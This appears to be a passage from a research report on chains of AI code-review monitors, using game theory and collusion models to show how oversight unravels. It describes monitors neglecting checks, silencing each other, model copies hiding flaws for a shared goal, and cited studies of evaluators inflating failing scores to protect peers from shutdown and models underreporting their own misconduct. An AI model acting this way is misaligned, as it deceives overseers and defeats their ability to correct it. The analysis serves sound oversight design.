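A player who can reason backward may still doubt that the other player will, so these results don't show that people cannot do it. Chess players are an interesting test because they practise looking ahead. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that every grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first opportunity. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff tried to replicate this, none of their 16 grandmasters stopped at the first move, so skill at looking ahead evidently does not determine how somebody will play.

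Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) had people play many prisoner's dilemmas of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Most players came to cooperate with a cooperative partner up to a certain round, then defect. As they gained experience, the first defection came earlier. Cooperation unravelled slowly over many games, and players did not need to work out the whole backward induction argument in advance. They only had to learn that they earned more by defecting slightly before their partner. AI monitors might learn to neglect their task in the same gradual way if their training rewarded them for saving effort, even if they never reasoned about which monitor came last.

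### How AI models play

The broadest evidence on AI models comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in this report. The prompt gave the rules, the history so far and the total number of rounds, and replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters. The table shows some of the models' cooperation rates, in per cent, across the ten-round games that test cooperation.

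| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

According to Affonso's summary of earlier experiments, people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates. The approaching end had little to do with Opus 4.6's defections. Some of its opponents were programmed to defect, and it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated but 5% of the time after a defection. Its cooperation rate did not fall between rounds nine and ten.

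Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. But the experiment could not rule out that the models do not apply backward induction to such choices.

Gemini 3 Pro defected in every final round, but the defection did not spread to earlier rounds, as it would in unravelling. The model cooperated exactly as often in round nine as in round eight. Affonso compares this to the reputation-building of Kreps and his co-authors. A simpler explanation is that the frontier models (all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano) played only against fixed strategies, many of them conditional cooperators. Against tit for tat, defecting in round nine earns 5 and then 1, while waiting until round ten earns 3 and then 5. Anybody who suspected such an opponent would cooperate through round nine. The design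 therefore gave these models little reason to defect earlier, even if they were capable of reasoning back from the final round.

GPT-5 Nano's record is consistent with complete unravelling, but also with a model that treats each round in isolation and does no backward reasoning. In a monitoring chain, such a model would neglect its duty as the inspector but might well perform it as the auditor.

The figures have other limits. Each frontier model met each opponent only once per game, and the rate for Opus 4.6 is based on 72 games. The rates also pool several kinds of game, and zero cooperation in the last round isn't the correct prediction for all of them. In one, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, and that game has several equilibria.

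Cooperation also varies between models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three developers have released others since. An overseer who upgrades a monitor can't assume that the new model will act like the old one when nobody checks it.

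Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a different pattern in smaller models (the Qwen 2.5 family, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters). In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put in a common pot. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 but the token returned 1.6 to the group in total. People's contributions in this game fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

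Teo also gave the models different information about when the game would end. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might always continue than when it had a fixed length. When explicitly told that it was the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount in all but one condition. Teo concludes that it had learned to associate finite games with less cooperation but did not work out what to do from its position in the game. Smaller models didn't react to the horizon.

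Teo expects more capable models to defect in the last round, and describes Affonso's models as defecting at the end. The Gemini 3 models and GPT-4.1 do, but the most cooperative Claude models do not. Capability may be necessary for reasoning back from the end, but it does not determine whether a model acts on that reasoning.

### When the players do not know the end

An experiment can only test backward induction if the players know when the game will end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier work on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Seven models had played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and an exchange of promises, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The first version of the paper compared the results with constant defection, the equilibrium for players who know that round 15 is the last.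 Without that knowledge, conditional cooperation can also be an equilibrium, so high cooperation was not evidence that the models had failed to reason backward.

The correction also removed what had looked like a decline in cooperation. One model, Kimi K2, used up its output limit before giving an answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. As recorded, cooperation across all models fell to 76%. Counting only real answers, it was 94.5% in the first two rounds and still 89.5% in the last five.

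In a monitoring chain, too, a technical failure could look like neglect if the software treats an empty report from the auditor as "no fault found".

### How far neglect spreads when reasoning is shallow

Players can also reason backward only a few steps, as level-k theory describes. A one-step player assumes that the others don't think strategically and chooses its best reply to them, a two-step player assumes that the others are one-step players, and so on.

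If a monitor that does not think strategically just follows its instructions, the theory predicts that the monitors in the code-writing chain, with the usual costs and penalties, would behave as follows.

| Steps of reasoning | Inspector | Auditor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| 1 | Neglect | Duty | Duty |
| 2 | Neglect | Neglect | Duty |
| 3 | Neglect | Neglect | Neglect |

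The two-step reviewer does its job because it wrongly expects the auditor to check its work, and that mistake is enough to protect the code. A longer chain therefore helps only if the monitors reason a limited number of steps ahead. If they reason three steps ahead, for example, adding a fourth monitor above the inspector makes the reviewer do its job again.

A guessing game gives a rough idea of how many steps of reasoning players take. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Starting from 50, one step of reasoning leads to a guess of 33, two steps to 22 and three to 15, while unlimited reasoning leads to 0. People guess about 37 on average the first time they play. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which AI models guessed around 18, between two and three steps. Affonso tested three pairs of models,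 and in each pair the version that reasons at length before answering scored higher for strategic depth than the standard version.

The guessing game is famous, though, so a model may remember the solution without being able to reason similarly about a chain of monitors. If the ability does carry over, shallow reasoning will protect the lower levels less as models improve.

### From matrix games to monitoring

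In these experiments, the prompt gives each model the point value of every outcome. A monitor usually gets no such figures, and its preferences about effort and approval may be hard to discover. A model that defects to win points in a game may have no preference for avoiding the work of reading code.

The wording of a task can also change behaviour. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a bluffing game in which players claim a value at least as high as their true one and can challenge each other's claims. When they replaced the original description with a formal or a minimal one, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low values rose from 8% to 65–67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed close to 59% under all three descriptions. The incentives were the same in each case, though the new descriptions may have made it easier to notice that bluffing was an option.

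People are also sensitive to how a game is presented. Hu and colleagues had the same participants play six centipede games in different formats. The games went on longer when players chose a stopping point in advance than when they decided move by move, although standard theory treats the two formats as equivalent. A monitor that plans its checks in advance may also behave differently from one that decides case by case.

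Above all, when Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in round ten of a matrix game, it gives up points to benefit the other player, whereas a monitor's duty is to the overseer. The same disposition could make it a conscientious monitor if it regards the overseer as its partner, or a lenient one if it sympathises with the auditor whose work it is checking.

A more direct test would give one model the same audits at different positions in the chain and count how many planted errors it catches. If it catches fewer when it is told that nobody will check its work, it responds to being last. To test whether neglect spreads down the chain, the experimenter would have to place the model one level lower and compare how many errors it catches when told that its inspector is unchecked with how many it catches when told that its inspector is checked.

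## Bribes and silence between neighbouring monitors

Suppose the auditor finds that the reviewer approved a batch of code without reading it. If the auditor reports this, the reviewer receives a penalty of 10. If the overseer pays nothing for such reports, the reviewer can offer the auditor 5 to stay silent, and both end up 5 better off than if the auditor had reported it. The overseer's records look the same as if the review had been honest.

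This kind of failure can happen even when checks are free, because the auditor has already looked. Let *R* be the reward the overseer pays the auditor for reporting the finding, and *P* the penalty the reviewer then suffers. A report changes the pair's combined payoff by *R* − *P*, while silence leaves it unchanged, so both can gain from silence whenever *R* is less than *P*. With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 10, any side payment between 4 and 10 from the reviewer to the auditor leaves both better off than a report would.

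To prevent such deals, the overseer must make the reward for a report at least as large as the exposed monitor's loss. A heavier penalty discourages neglect, but raising *P* from 10 to 100 also raises the necessary reward from 10 to 100. Lowering both helps up to a point. With a penalty of 3, the reviewer still does its duty if the auditor does, because it would lose 1.5 on average by neglecting its duty and loses only 1 by doing it. A reward of 3 is then enough to get the auditor to report neglect. But any reward also gives the auditor a reason to report neglect that never happened, which is the main difficulty in long chains.

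Most of the theory concerns money bribes to police officers, tax auditors and pollution inspectors. An AI monitor might accept something else, since a side payment only has to be something that one party can give and the other values.

### Bribes that still deter

A monitor that takes bribes can protect the overseer better than one that never checks. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, assumes that an officer and an offender split the gain from silence equally. If the overseer pays no rewards, a worker facing a penalty of 10 therefore pays a corrupt reviewer 5. The reviewer catches the worker half the time when it looks, so the worker loses 2.5 on average by cutting corners. That is half of what it would lose with an honest reviewer, but still more than the 1 it saves.

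The prospect of side payments also gives the reviewer a reason to check the worker's code, even if nobody checks the reviewer. This reason disappears if the worker always behaves, because the reviewer then finds nothing it could be paid to hide. With the usual numbers, Mishra's model has an equilibrium in which the worker cuts corners in 40% of cases and the reviewer checks 40% of cases. A check earns the reviewer 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1 on average, which equals the cost of checking. Cutting corners loses the worker the same amount on average, which equals what it saves. If the penalty rises to 100, both rates fall to 4%. If the reviewer never checked, the worker would cut corners every time. But whether the reviewer is idle or bribed, the overseer never receives a report, so it cannot correct the faulty code.

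A reviewer that takes a bribe to stay silent then has that bribe to hide from the auditor. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, pointed out that earlier models had ignored this. An official bargaining over a bribe has to consider that somebody may discover the deal, and that the official will then face a similar bargain as the one offering the bribe.

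Mishra builds on their model by adding a second officer who is just as corrupt. In the code-writing chain, suppose the auditor discovers the reviewer's deal with probability 0.5, and the reviewer would receive a penalty of 10 if the auditor reported it. The auditor accepts 5 to stay silent, so a reviewer that takes a side payment gives up 2.5 on average. The reviewer therefore demands 6.25 from the worker instead of 5. The overseer can also outbid the worker with a smaller reward. Without an auditor, the reviewer would need 10 to report honestly, but 7.5 is enough with a corrupt auditor, and 5 would be enough with an honest one.

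The same calculation works for longer chains. In the table, all the monitors above the reviewer take bribes and get no rewards from the overseer.

| Corrupt monitors above the reviewer | Worker's payment if the reviewer gets no reward | Reward needed for the reviewer to report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 6.64 | 6.72 |
| Unlimited | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first added monitor. Even with an unlimited number of corrupt monitors, the necessary reward would be higher than with a single honest auditor.

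These figures assume that the monitors keep looking. When Mishra lets the officers choose their own effort, the second officer looks only because there are bribes to the first to find. Some bribery therefore persists as long as the reward for honest reporting is lower than the offender's penalty. The second officer's effort also has a cost, and Mishra finds that adding this officer is worthwhile only if the offence does serious harm and rewards and penalties cannot be made large. Otherwise the overseer does better to raise the penalty and keep a single officer.

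### Two reviewers instead of a reviewer and an auditor

Mishra also considers two officers who watch the same person independently. A bribe to one then buys little protection, because the other may still catch the offender, so the offender offers less. In one of Mishra's examples, the offence is worth 15 to the offender, the fine is 16 and the reward for reporting is 8. With two independent officers, the offender would pay the first only 7.5, which is less than the reward, so the officer reports honestly. If one officer instead monitors the other, with a penalty of 20 for taking bribes, the monitored officer takes a bribe in about 85% of the cases they detect.

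Overlap nevertheless leads to more offences in this example. Only one officer can collect the reward for any offence, so each has less reason to look. If full effort costs an officer 4, the offender breaks the rules 80% of the time with overlapping officers and 50% with the hierarchy. The overlapping officers spend less effort in total, but by Mishra's calculation this saving outweighs the harm from the extra offences only if each offence does less than about 3 in harm. For more serious offences, the hierarchy is better despite its bribes.

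Mishra rules out deals between the two overlapping officers, but an overseer who uses two copies of the same model to review code can't be sure the copies won't make one.

### Rewards that depend on wrongdoing

Raising the reward for reporting gradually may only increase the bribe needed to prevent a report. Bardhan (1997) explains this with a model by Dilip Mookherjee and I. P. L. Png, in which an inspector monitors a polluting factory. As the inspector's reward for reporting rises, the inspector demands a larger bribe, and bribery ends only when the demand exceeds what the factory will pay. In the code-writing chain without an auditor, raising the reviewer's reward from 0 to 8 would raise the side payment from 5 to 9, and the overseer would still receive no reports. If the reward rose above 10, the reports would start immediately.

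The small increases reduce pollution somewhat, because a factory pollutes less when it must pay larger bribes. Higher penalties for corrupt inspectors can increase pollution, because they make bribes less profitable and the inspector then puts less effort into finding pollution. Bardhan notes that the model supports heavier penalties for those who pay bribes and lighter ones for those who take them, contrary to usual practice.

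Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, warns that paying inspectors a commission for reporting violations may also lead them to report violations that did not happen, and that it may be impossible to prevent both forms of corruption at once. An inspector who can make false reports can also demand money from honest firms. If a reviewer could extract 5 from every worker, honest or not, the payment would no longer deter workers from cutting corners.

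Sanyal (1998), in *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration*, studies tax auditors whose rewards depend on the evasion they detect. In the short run, suitable rewards make them truthful without any higher auditors to check them, but in the long run, when the same parties keep meeting, no number of levels of higher auditors can keep them truthful. This contradicts a 1991 paper by Sanyal and two co-authors, which concluded that a single level of superauditors would be enough.

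Mishra's earlier paper suggests why time makes such a difference. Officers who earn money only from offences lose their income if everybody obeys the law, so they would like a reputation for being lazy and corrupt. Suppose a taxpayer saves 9 a year by evading tax and faces a fine of 10, while the auditor gets 12 for reporting the evasion. In a single audit, the auditor reports, because the taxpayer would not pay a bribe as large as 12. But if being reported would make the taxpayer honest from then on, the auditor gets 12 once and then nothing. A bribe of 8 every year brings the auditor 16 by the second year and leaves the taxpayer 1 better off each year than obeying the law. A superauditor who earns money by detecting bribes has a similar interest in letting them continue.

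The remedy is to base the rewards on the tax collected, so that honest taxpayers are a source of income too. According to *Income tax evasion and bribe chains* (Sanyal, 2000), this can keep taxpayers truthful over repeated encounters. The number of levels then does not affect honesty, but it does affect how much revenue the government keeps after paying for the audits.

Sanyal also agrees with Basu and colleagues that a small reward can stop a large leak, because each member of a bribe chain usually gets only a small part of the total. For instance, if five officials share a bribe of 60 equally, a reward of slightly more than 12 could persuade one of them to report it. But this works only if the other four don't give that official a larger share.

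An equivalent of tax revenue is harder to find for code review. A government can count the tax it has received without asking the auditors. An overseer can count approved changes just as easily, but a reward based on that number would encourage the reviewer to approve everything. The overseer would need to measure how much of the code works, and it cannot learn that from the monitors alone.

### An endless chain of accusers

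These models have few levels, or leave the last monitor free to take bribes. Strulovici's chain of accusers always has another monitor, so backward induction has no last step to start from. The setting is similar enough to the code-writing chain to use the same names.

The worker decides whether to break the rules. The reviewer can then pay *c* to investigate, which reveals a violation with probability *d*, or skip the investigation and learn nothing. Either way, it announces that the worker is guilty or that it found nothing. If it reports finding nothing, the case is closed. If it accuses the worker, it gets a reward, the worker gets a penalty, and the auditor takes over.

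The auditor has to establish whether the reviewer had evidence, because an accusation made without evidence counts as misconduct even if the worker is guilty. The auditor faces the same choices as the reviewer. If it accuses the reviewer, the inspector investigates the auditor, and so on without end. A monitor that discovers misconduct can also sell its silence to the system it caught.

Strulovici first works out when a monitor will report a genuine discovery. Number the worker 0, the reviewer 1, the auditor 2 and so on. Let *R*ₙ be the reward of monitor *n* for an accusation, *P*ₙ the penalty it receives if the next monitor accuses it, and α the chance that the next monitor does so falsely. The monitor reports what it has found only if

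*R*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁ + α*P*ₙ.

As in the bargain at the start of the section, the reward has to cover the penalty that silence would save the accused. Here it also has to cover the risk the accuser takes by speaking up, because closing the case would have ended the matter. If the reviewer faces a penalty of 10, the auditor faces a penalty of 20, and the inspector makes a false accusation one time in ten, the auditor needs a reward of at least 12, which is 10 plus a tenth of 20.

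If the reward is lower than this, every genuine discovery ends in a deal, so any accusation that reaches the overseer must be a lie. Strulovici therefore looks for arrangements in which the reward is high enough at every level.

The rewards can't be made very large, because that would also encourage lying. A monitor can investigate and report honestly, accuse without looking, investigate and accuse whatever it finds, or close the case without looking. Suppose the next monitor investigates and reports honestly with probability β and accuses regardless of the facts with probability δ. Accusing without looking then earns the monitor an average of *R*ₙ − (*d*β + δ)*P*ₙ. If this is more than 0, the monitor will always accuse. So the penalty for a false accusation must be high enough to cancel the reward.

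Each requirement raises the amount needed for the other. In the best case, every later monitor investigates truthfully. If the worker's penalty is 10, the reviewer needs a reward of 10 to turn down a bribe. The auditor detects a false accusation only half the time, so the penalty for one must be at least 20 to make it unprofitable. But a reviewer facing a penalty of 20 would pay up to 20 for the auditor's silence, so the auditor needs a reward of 20. The penalty for a false accusation by the auditor and the inspector's reward must then both be 40, and so on.

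| Monitor | Least reward for refusing a bribe | Least penalty for a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 10 | 20 |
| Auditor | 20 | 40 |
| Inspector | 40 | 80 |
| Fourth monitor | 80 | 160 |
| Fifth monitor | 160 | 320 |

If the overseer can pay no more than 100, the fifth monitor will accept a bribe to stay silent. The fourth monitor then does no worse by making a false accusation than a true one, so it has no reason to pay for an investigation. By the lemma about chains that fail in the middle, the failure spreads down the chain to the reviewer.

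Strulovici's theorem follows from this. If detection is less than certain and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in a collusion-free equilibrium ever investigates truthfully. An endless chain has no last monitor, but a limited budget has much the same effect as having one, because it creates a level at which the overseer can no longer outbid the monitor below. This holds even if the monitors never reach that level, because they can foresee it, as with the blood samples that would eventually run out.

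Strulovici's summary answers the question of who will guard the guardians, under these assumptions, with "no one."

### How quickly the budget runs out

The proof of the theorem uses a much slower rate of growth than the doubling in the table. It uses a weaker form of the earlier condition on how likely the next monitor must be to investigate truthfully: the probability must be at least *c* divided by the penalty. If no reward exceeds a ceiling *M*, no penalty can exceed it either, because the reward for exposing a monitor must be at least as large as that monitor's penalty. So the probability must be at least *c*/*M*. From this it follows that rewards must grow at each level by a factor of at least

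*G* = 1 / (*d* × *c*/*M* + 1 − *c*/*M*).

With *c* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and a ceiling of 100, the least probability is 0.01 and *G* is 1/0.995, or about 1.005. At this rate, about half a per cent per level, a reward would need 919 levels to grow from 1 to 100. That growth is enough to prove the theorem, because any steady growth eventually passes any ceiling. But nobody would build a chain of 919 monitors, so a reader could conclude from this figure that an overseer with a moderate budget need not worry.

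That impression would be wrong, because growth this slow would require a useless chain. Each monitor would investigate truthfully in only 1% of the cases that reached it and make an accusation regardless of the facts in the other 99%. The main deterrent to false accusations would be that the next monitor would almost certainly accuse the accuser anyway.

Even in this chain, the penalty would have to grow faster than that. To simplify the proof, Strulovici leaves out the compensation that honest monitors need for the risk of false accusations. That compensation is enormous if 99% of monitors accuse blindly. Strulovici combines both requirements in full for a more general version of the model, where the penalty must grow by a factor of at least 1/(*d*β) at each level. The table compares the two results.

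| Chance that the next monitor investigates truthfully | Least growth in the proof, if all others accuse blindly | Levels needed to grow from 1 to 100 at that rate | Least growth when the risk of false accusation is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 90 | 20 |
| 1% | 1.005 | 919 | 200 |

The payments at least double at every level when *d* is 0.5, and they grow faster if the monitors are less reliable. An overseer with a budget of 100 would reach that limit after a handful of levels rather than hundreds.

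Better detection slows the growth. If a truthful monitor detects a false accusation with probability 0.9, the payments need to grow by only 11% per level, so they take 22 levels to rise from 10 to 100. If detection is certain, the payments don't need to grow, and the theorem no longer applies.

Short chains are also affordable if the last monitor is reliable. If the overseer can be sure that the inspector is honest, the auditor needs a reward of 20 and a penalty of 40 for false accusations, and the sequence stops there.

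The overseer would seldom have to pay the largest rewards, because a case reaches the fourth monitor only after three accusations in a row. But the monitors have to believe that it could. A promise of 160 from an overseer with a budget of 100 is worth at most 100 to a monitor, however unlikely the case is to get that far.

### When silence can be punished

In the basic model, a monitor that closes a case is safe because nobody checks a finding of "nothing wrong". But most of the failures that concern an overseer of AI reviewers are mistaken findings of this kind. For example, a reviewer approves bad code, and the auditor's job is to check that approval.

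Strulovici sketches an extension in which each monitor faces an investigation whatever it announced. A monitor that sells its silence then risks discovery by the next monitor, so its neighbour must pay more for that silence. The payments must still grow without limit if the probability of detecting a false accusation and the probability of detecting neglect or a hidden finding add up to less than 1. If the sum is 1 or more, it no longer follows that the payments must grow. In the running example, both probabilities are 0.5, so the sum is exactly 1.

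An endless chain can then work with modest, constant payments. Suppose the next monitor detects a false accusation with probability 0.9 and neglect or a hidden finding with probability 0.5. The difference is plausible for code, since an auditor can run the program to see whether a reported fault is real. Let every penalty be 10 and every reward 6. If all the other monitors are honest, a monitor that finds nothing has these options:

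| Monitor's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Investigate and report honestly | −1 |
| Close the case without looking | −5 |
| Make an accusation without looking | −3 |

If the monitor finds misconduct, reporting it changes the pair's combined payoff by −4, a reward of 6 minus a penalty of 10. Silence changes it by −5 on average, because the next monitor may expose the deal, so the two have nothing to gain from a bribe. Honest conduct at every level is an equilibrium, even though the reward is lower than the penalty.

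The impossibility result therefore depends heavily on what the overseer can check, and it does not show that bribery must defeat every endless chain of AI reviewers. However, this equilibrium requires that every monitor have another above it, and a real chain of three has none above the inspector. It would also fail if larger groups colluded. A reviewer and an auditor that brought the inspector into their deal in advance would have no next monitor to deter them.

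### Payments and promises

Strulovici's theorem assumes that the monitors care only about their own payoffs. A monitor that refuses bribes on principle would stop rewards from growing at its level, as the honest inspector does. The theorem also assumes that neighbours can pay each other and will always find an agreement that benefits both.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) examines how to pay people for honest reports when some of them may collude. If all of them can collude and make side payments, ensuring honest reports is impossible, because those who gain from a lie can always compensate those who lose by it. If they cannot transfer value, honest reporting can still be the only equilibrium, or one attractive enough for the participants to choose. In the bargain between the auditor and the reviewer, an auditor that cannot receive anything from the reviewer would need only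 a tiny reward to prefer reporting, so the overseer would no longer have to match the penalty of 10.

The paper associates transferable payoffs mainly with cases where one person controls several online identities. Such a person needs no payments between them, since a gain to one identity makes up for a loss to another. Copies of an AI model would be in the same position if they all pursued a shared goal, but not if each copy cared only about its own reward.

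Even where payments are possible, the parties have to trust each other. The auditor could take the reviewer's payment and report it anyway, or the reviewer could promise to pay later and then not pay. This problem doesn't arise in Strulovici's model, where neighbours always carry out any deal that benefits both. People can't enforce bribes in court, but software may have other means. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) points to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, which the parties to a corrupt deal can use to commit themselves in advance.

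That paper considers networks in which observers report on a source, such as a device that provides a service. It proves that it is essentially impossible both to give observers a strict incentive to be truthful and to prevent them from colluding with the source. Since anyone can join such a network, the source may even pose as its own observers. A worker that could start its own reviewers would have the same opportunity.

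Deals are also harder to reach when more parties must agree. Strulovici suggests that placing two or more monitors at each level might hinder collusion, though the overseer would then need a way to combine their findings. Uncertainty about who else is watching can prevent a deal too, because neither party knows how much protection it would get.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) takes the more direct approach of rewarding an agent for reporting collusion with more than the most it could gain by taking part. Its proposed rules are for groups of AI agents that act in the physical world. The reporting agent must put down a deposit, which it loses if its report is rejected. It can claim the reward only if it reports before the collusion starts to cause damage, so that it can't take its share of the profits first and collect the reward afterwards.

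The deposit plays the same role as the penalty for false accusations in Strulovici's chain. With a reward of 12, a false report that has a 10% chance of being accepted is unprofitable if the deposit is more than 12 × 0.1/0.9, or about 1.33. If the chance of acceptance is 50%, the deposit must be more than 12. So a small deposit is enough if someone can reliably tell true reports from false ones. If the judge is another self-interested AI monitor, it may be willing to sell its verdict, and the overseer has to outbid that bribe as well.

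## What could move an AI monitor to report or stay silent

A code-reviewing model has no salary or savings, so it is unclear what a penalty of 10 or a side payment of 5 would mean to it. Whatever moves it to report or stay silent must come from its training, its instructions or how it treats the system it is checking.

### Rewards in training and goals in instructions

During training, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Suppose a developer trains the reviewer on practice cases and deducts the costs and penalties of the running example from its score. Careless reviews then score lower on average than honest ones, so training makes honest reviews more likely, even if the reviewer never reasons about penalties. After deployment, its weights normally stay fixed, so a penalty for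 neglect can affect its behaviour only if the developer trains it again or if it acts as though it wanted to avoid the penalty.

A trained monitor may therefore act out of something like habit. It may keep checking carefully at the end of a chain, where nobody could catch it being careless, because its training reinforced careful checking. But if the developer trained the inspector in its actual position, with no later check, careless audits would score 1 point higher than honest ones every time. Training would then produce the idle inspector that backward induction predicts, even if the inspector never reasoned about being last.

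Instructions can also give a model goals, and so something to gain or lose. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models set prices for competing sellers and told each model how far ahead to look when maximising profit. Two models with long horizons settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, while two that considered only immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price. A side payment from the worker to the reviewer would have to serve a goal of this kind, for instance by helping the reviewer finish another task sooner.

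Promising a model a reward for reports can lead it to file reports without making those reports useful. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested four models on 150 cases designed to tempt them into misconduct. Some were maths and science questions with a planted hint or a leaked answer, and others were requests for advice in which the model might stereotype the user. The models could report their own misconduct by opening a channel to an AI or a human monitor. GPT-5 then read each session and judged whether it warranted a report.

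When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. The figure rose to about 87% when the instructions required them to use the reporting tools at least once, and to about 147% when their evaluation depended on it. It could exceed 100% because it also counted unwarranted reports. The additional reports were about minor cases, and the models never reported misconduct that GPT-5 rated as severe. Economists expect similar behavior from inspectors paid a commission for each violation they report.

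Golchin and Wetter also varied which monitors the models could choose. When the models had to report or earned credit for it, most preferred the AI monitor to the human one. In another version, they could choose between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer. They mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost never the lead. When reporting was optional, there were too few reports to measure a preference. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models sought out the most lenient monitor. But the models also described their misconduct as minor, so they may have avoided the lead because employees don't normally take minor matters to the most senior person.

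Self-interest is a plausible explanation for the 16%, since each model had only itself to report. Joint action is not plausible, because no other system was involved. The models may also have failed to notice what they had done. Golchin and Wetter argue that models this skilled with tools must have been unwilling to report, but skill with tools does not help a model recognise that a hint has swayed its answer.

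### Copies that share a goal

Side payments are unnecessary if the monitors already share a goal. Suppose the reviewer, the auditor and the inspector are copies of one model, and all act as though they wanted the new software released on time. The reviewer finds a serious flaw but doesn't report it, because a report would delay the release. In the economic models, if the auditor discovered this, the reviewer would have to offer it something to stay silent. Here the auditor stays silent without being offered anything, because it has the same goal, and so does the inspector.

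In game theory, players who always receive the same payoff as each other can be analysed almost as a single player with several moves. Such players can still fail to coordinate when they have several good plans to choose from, but silence takes little coordination. Each copy only has to report "no fault found", which is also what it would report in an ordinary case.

When the monitors in a chain are copies with the same goal, an auditor that expects the inspector to check its work carefully will still hide the flaw, because the inspector will hide it too. This failure does not start at the last monitor and unravel backward, so the remedies for unravelling do not help. An endless chain, a random audit depth or a hidden position makes a monitor expect that another may come after it, but that does not deter a monitor if the next one shares its goal.

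Only a check by somebody with a different goal can deter these monitors. Suppose a timely release is worth 8 to the shared goal, and that an outside check exposes the flaw with probability *e* before the release. If that happens, the overseer replaces every copy, which costs the shared goal 10. Silence is then worth

8(1 − *e*) − 10*e* = 8 − 18*e*,

while reporting the flaw is worth 0. The copies therefore report it only if *e* is at least 8/18, or about 0.44. The number of copies doesn't appear in the calculation, so the overseer gains nothing by adding a fourth.

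A shared goal can also help the overseer. If that goal is for the overseer to have accurate reports, all the copies, including the inspector, will report the flaw. A chain of copies with the same goal is therefore about as trustworthy as a single copy.

Two copies of the same model can have different goals. When Keppo and colleagues told two copies of one model to maximise their own immediate profits, the copies charged competitive prices. A single owner of both sellers would have charged more, even if the prices lasted only one day, so the copies were acting as separate players. A reviewer instructed to find faults and a worker instructed to finish quickly may likewise have different goals, even if they are the same model.

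### Reluctance to harm a peer

A monitor may stay silent to protect the system it is checking. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested models in a fictional company where an accurate evaluation would lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, the evaluator scored 20 of the other model's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it graded a year of financial results from A to C. The results showed steady losses, so the honest grade was a C, which triggered the shutdown. The evaluator could learn about its past dealings with the other model, but nobody asked it to protect that model.

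Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that AI evaluators raised failing scores above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It found that evaluators favoured their peers, and more so when the evaluator and its peer had worked well together.

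The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the evaluators protected the human and the AI to a similar extent, which is evidence against the idea that AI models are especially loyal to each other. Potter and colleagues don't know what causes the behaviour. The explanations they suggest include role-playing, imitation of the training data and a notion of harm that safety training has made too broad. Some models may also have recognised the scenario as a test.

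The evaluators had nothing obvious to gain, and the peers did nothing to influence them, so their false reports were neither self-interested nor a joint action. The overseer would still receive the same false report as if evaluator and peer had colluded.

A simple calculation suggests that raising the reviewer's and auditor's penalties by the same factor would not offset such leniency. Suppose the auditor has found that the reviewer neglected its duty, each faces a penalty of 10, and the auditor gives the reviewer's losses a weight *a* relative to its own. Reporting the neglect then counts as a loss of 10*a* to the auditor. If the inspector does its duty, hiding the neglect gives the auditor a 0.5 chance of losing 10, an average loss of 5, so the auditor reports only if *a* is at most 0.5. If the overseer raises both penalties to 100, the auditor compares 100*a* with 50, and the threshold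 stays at 0.5.

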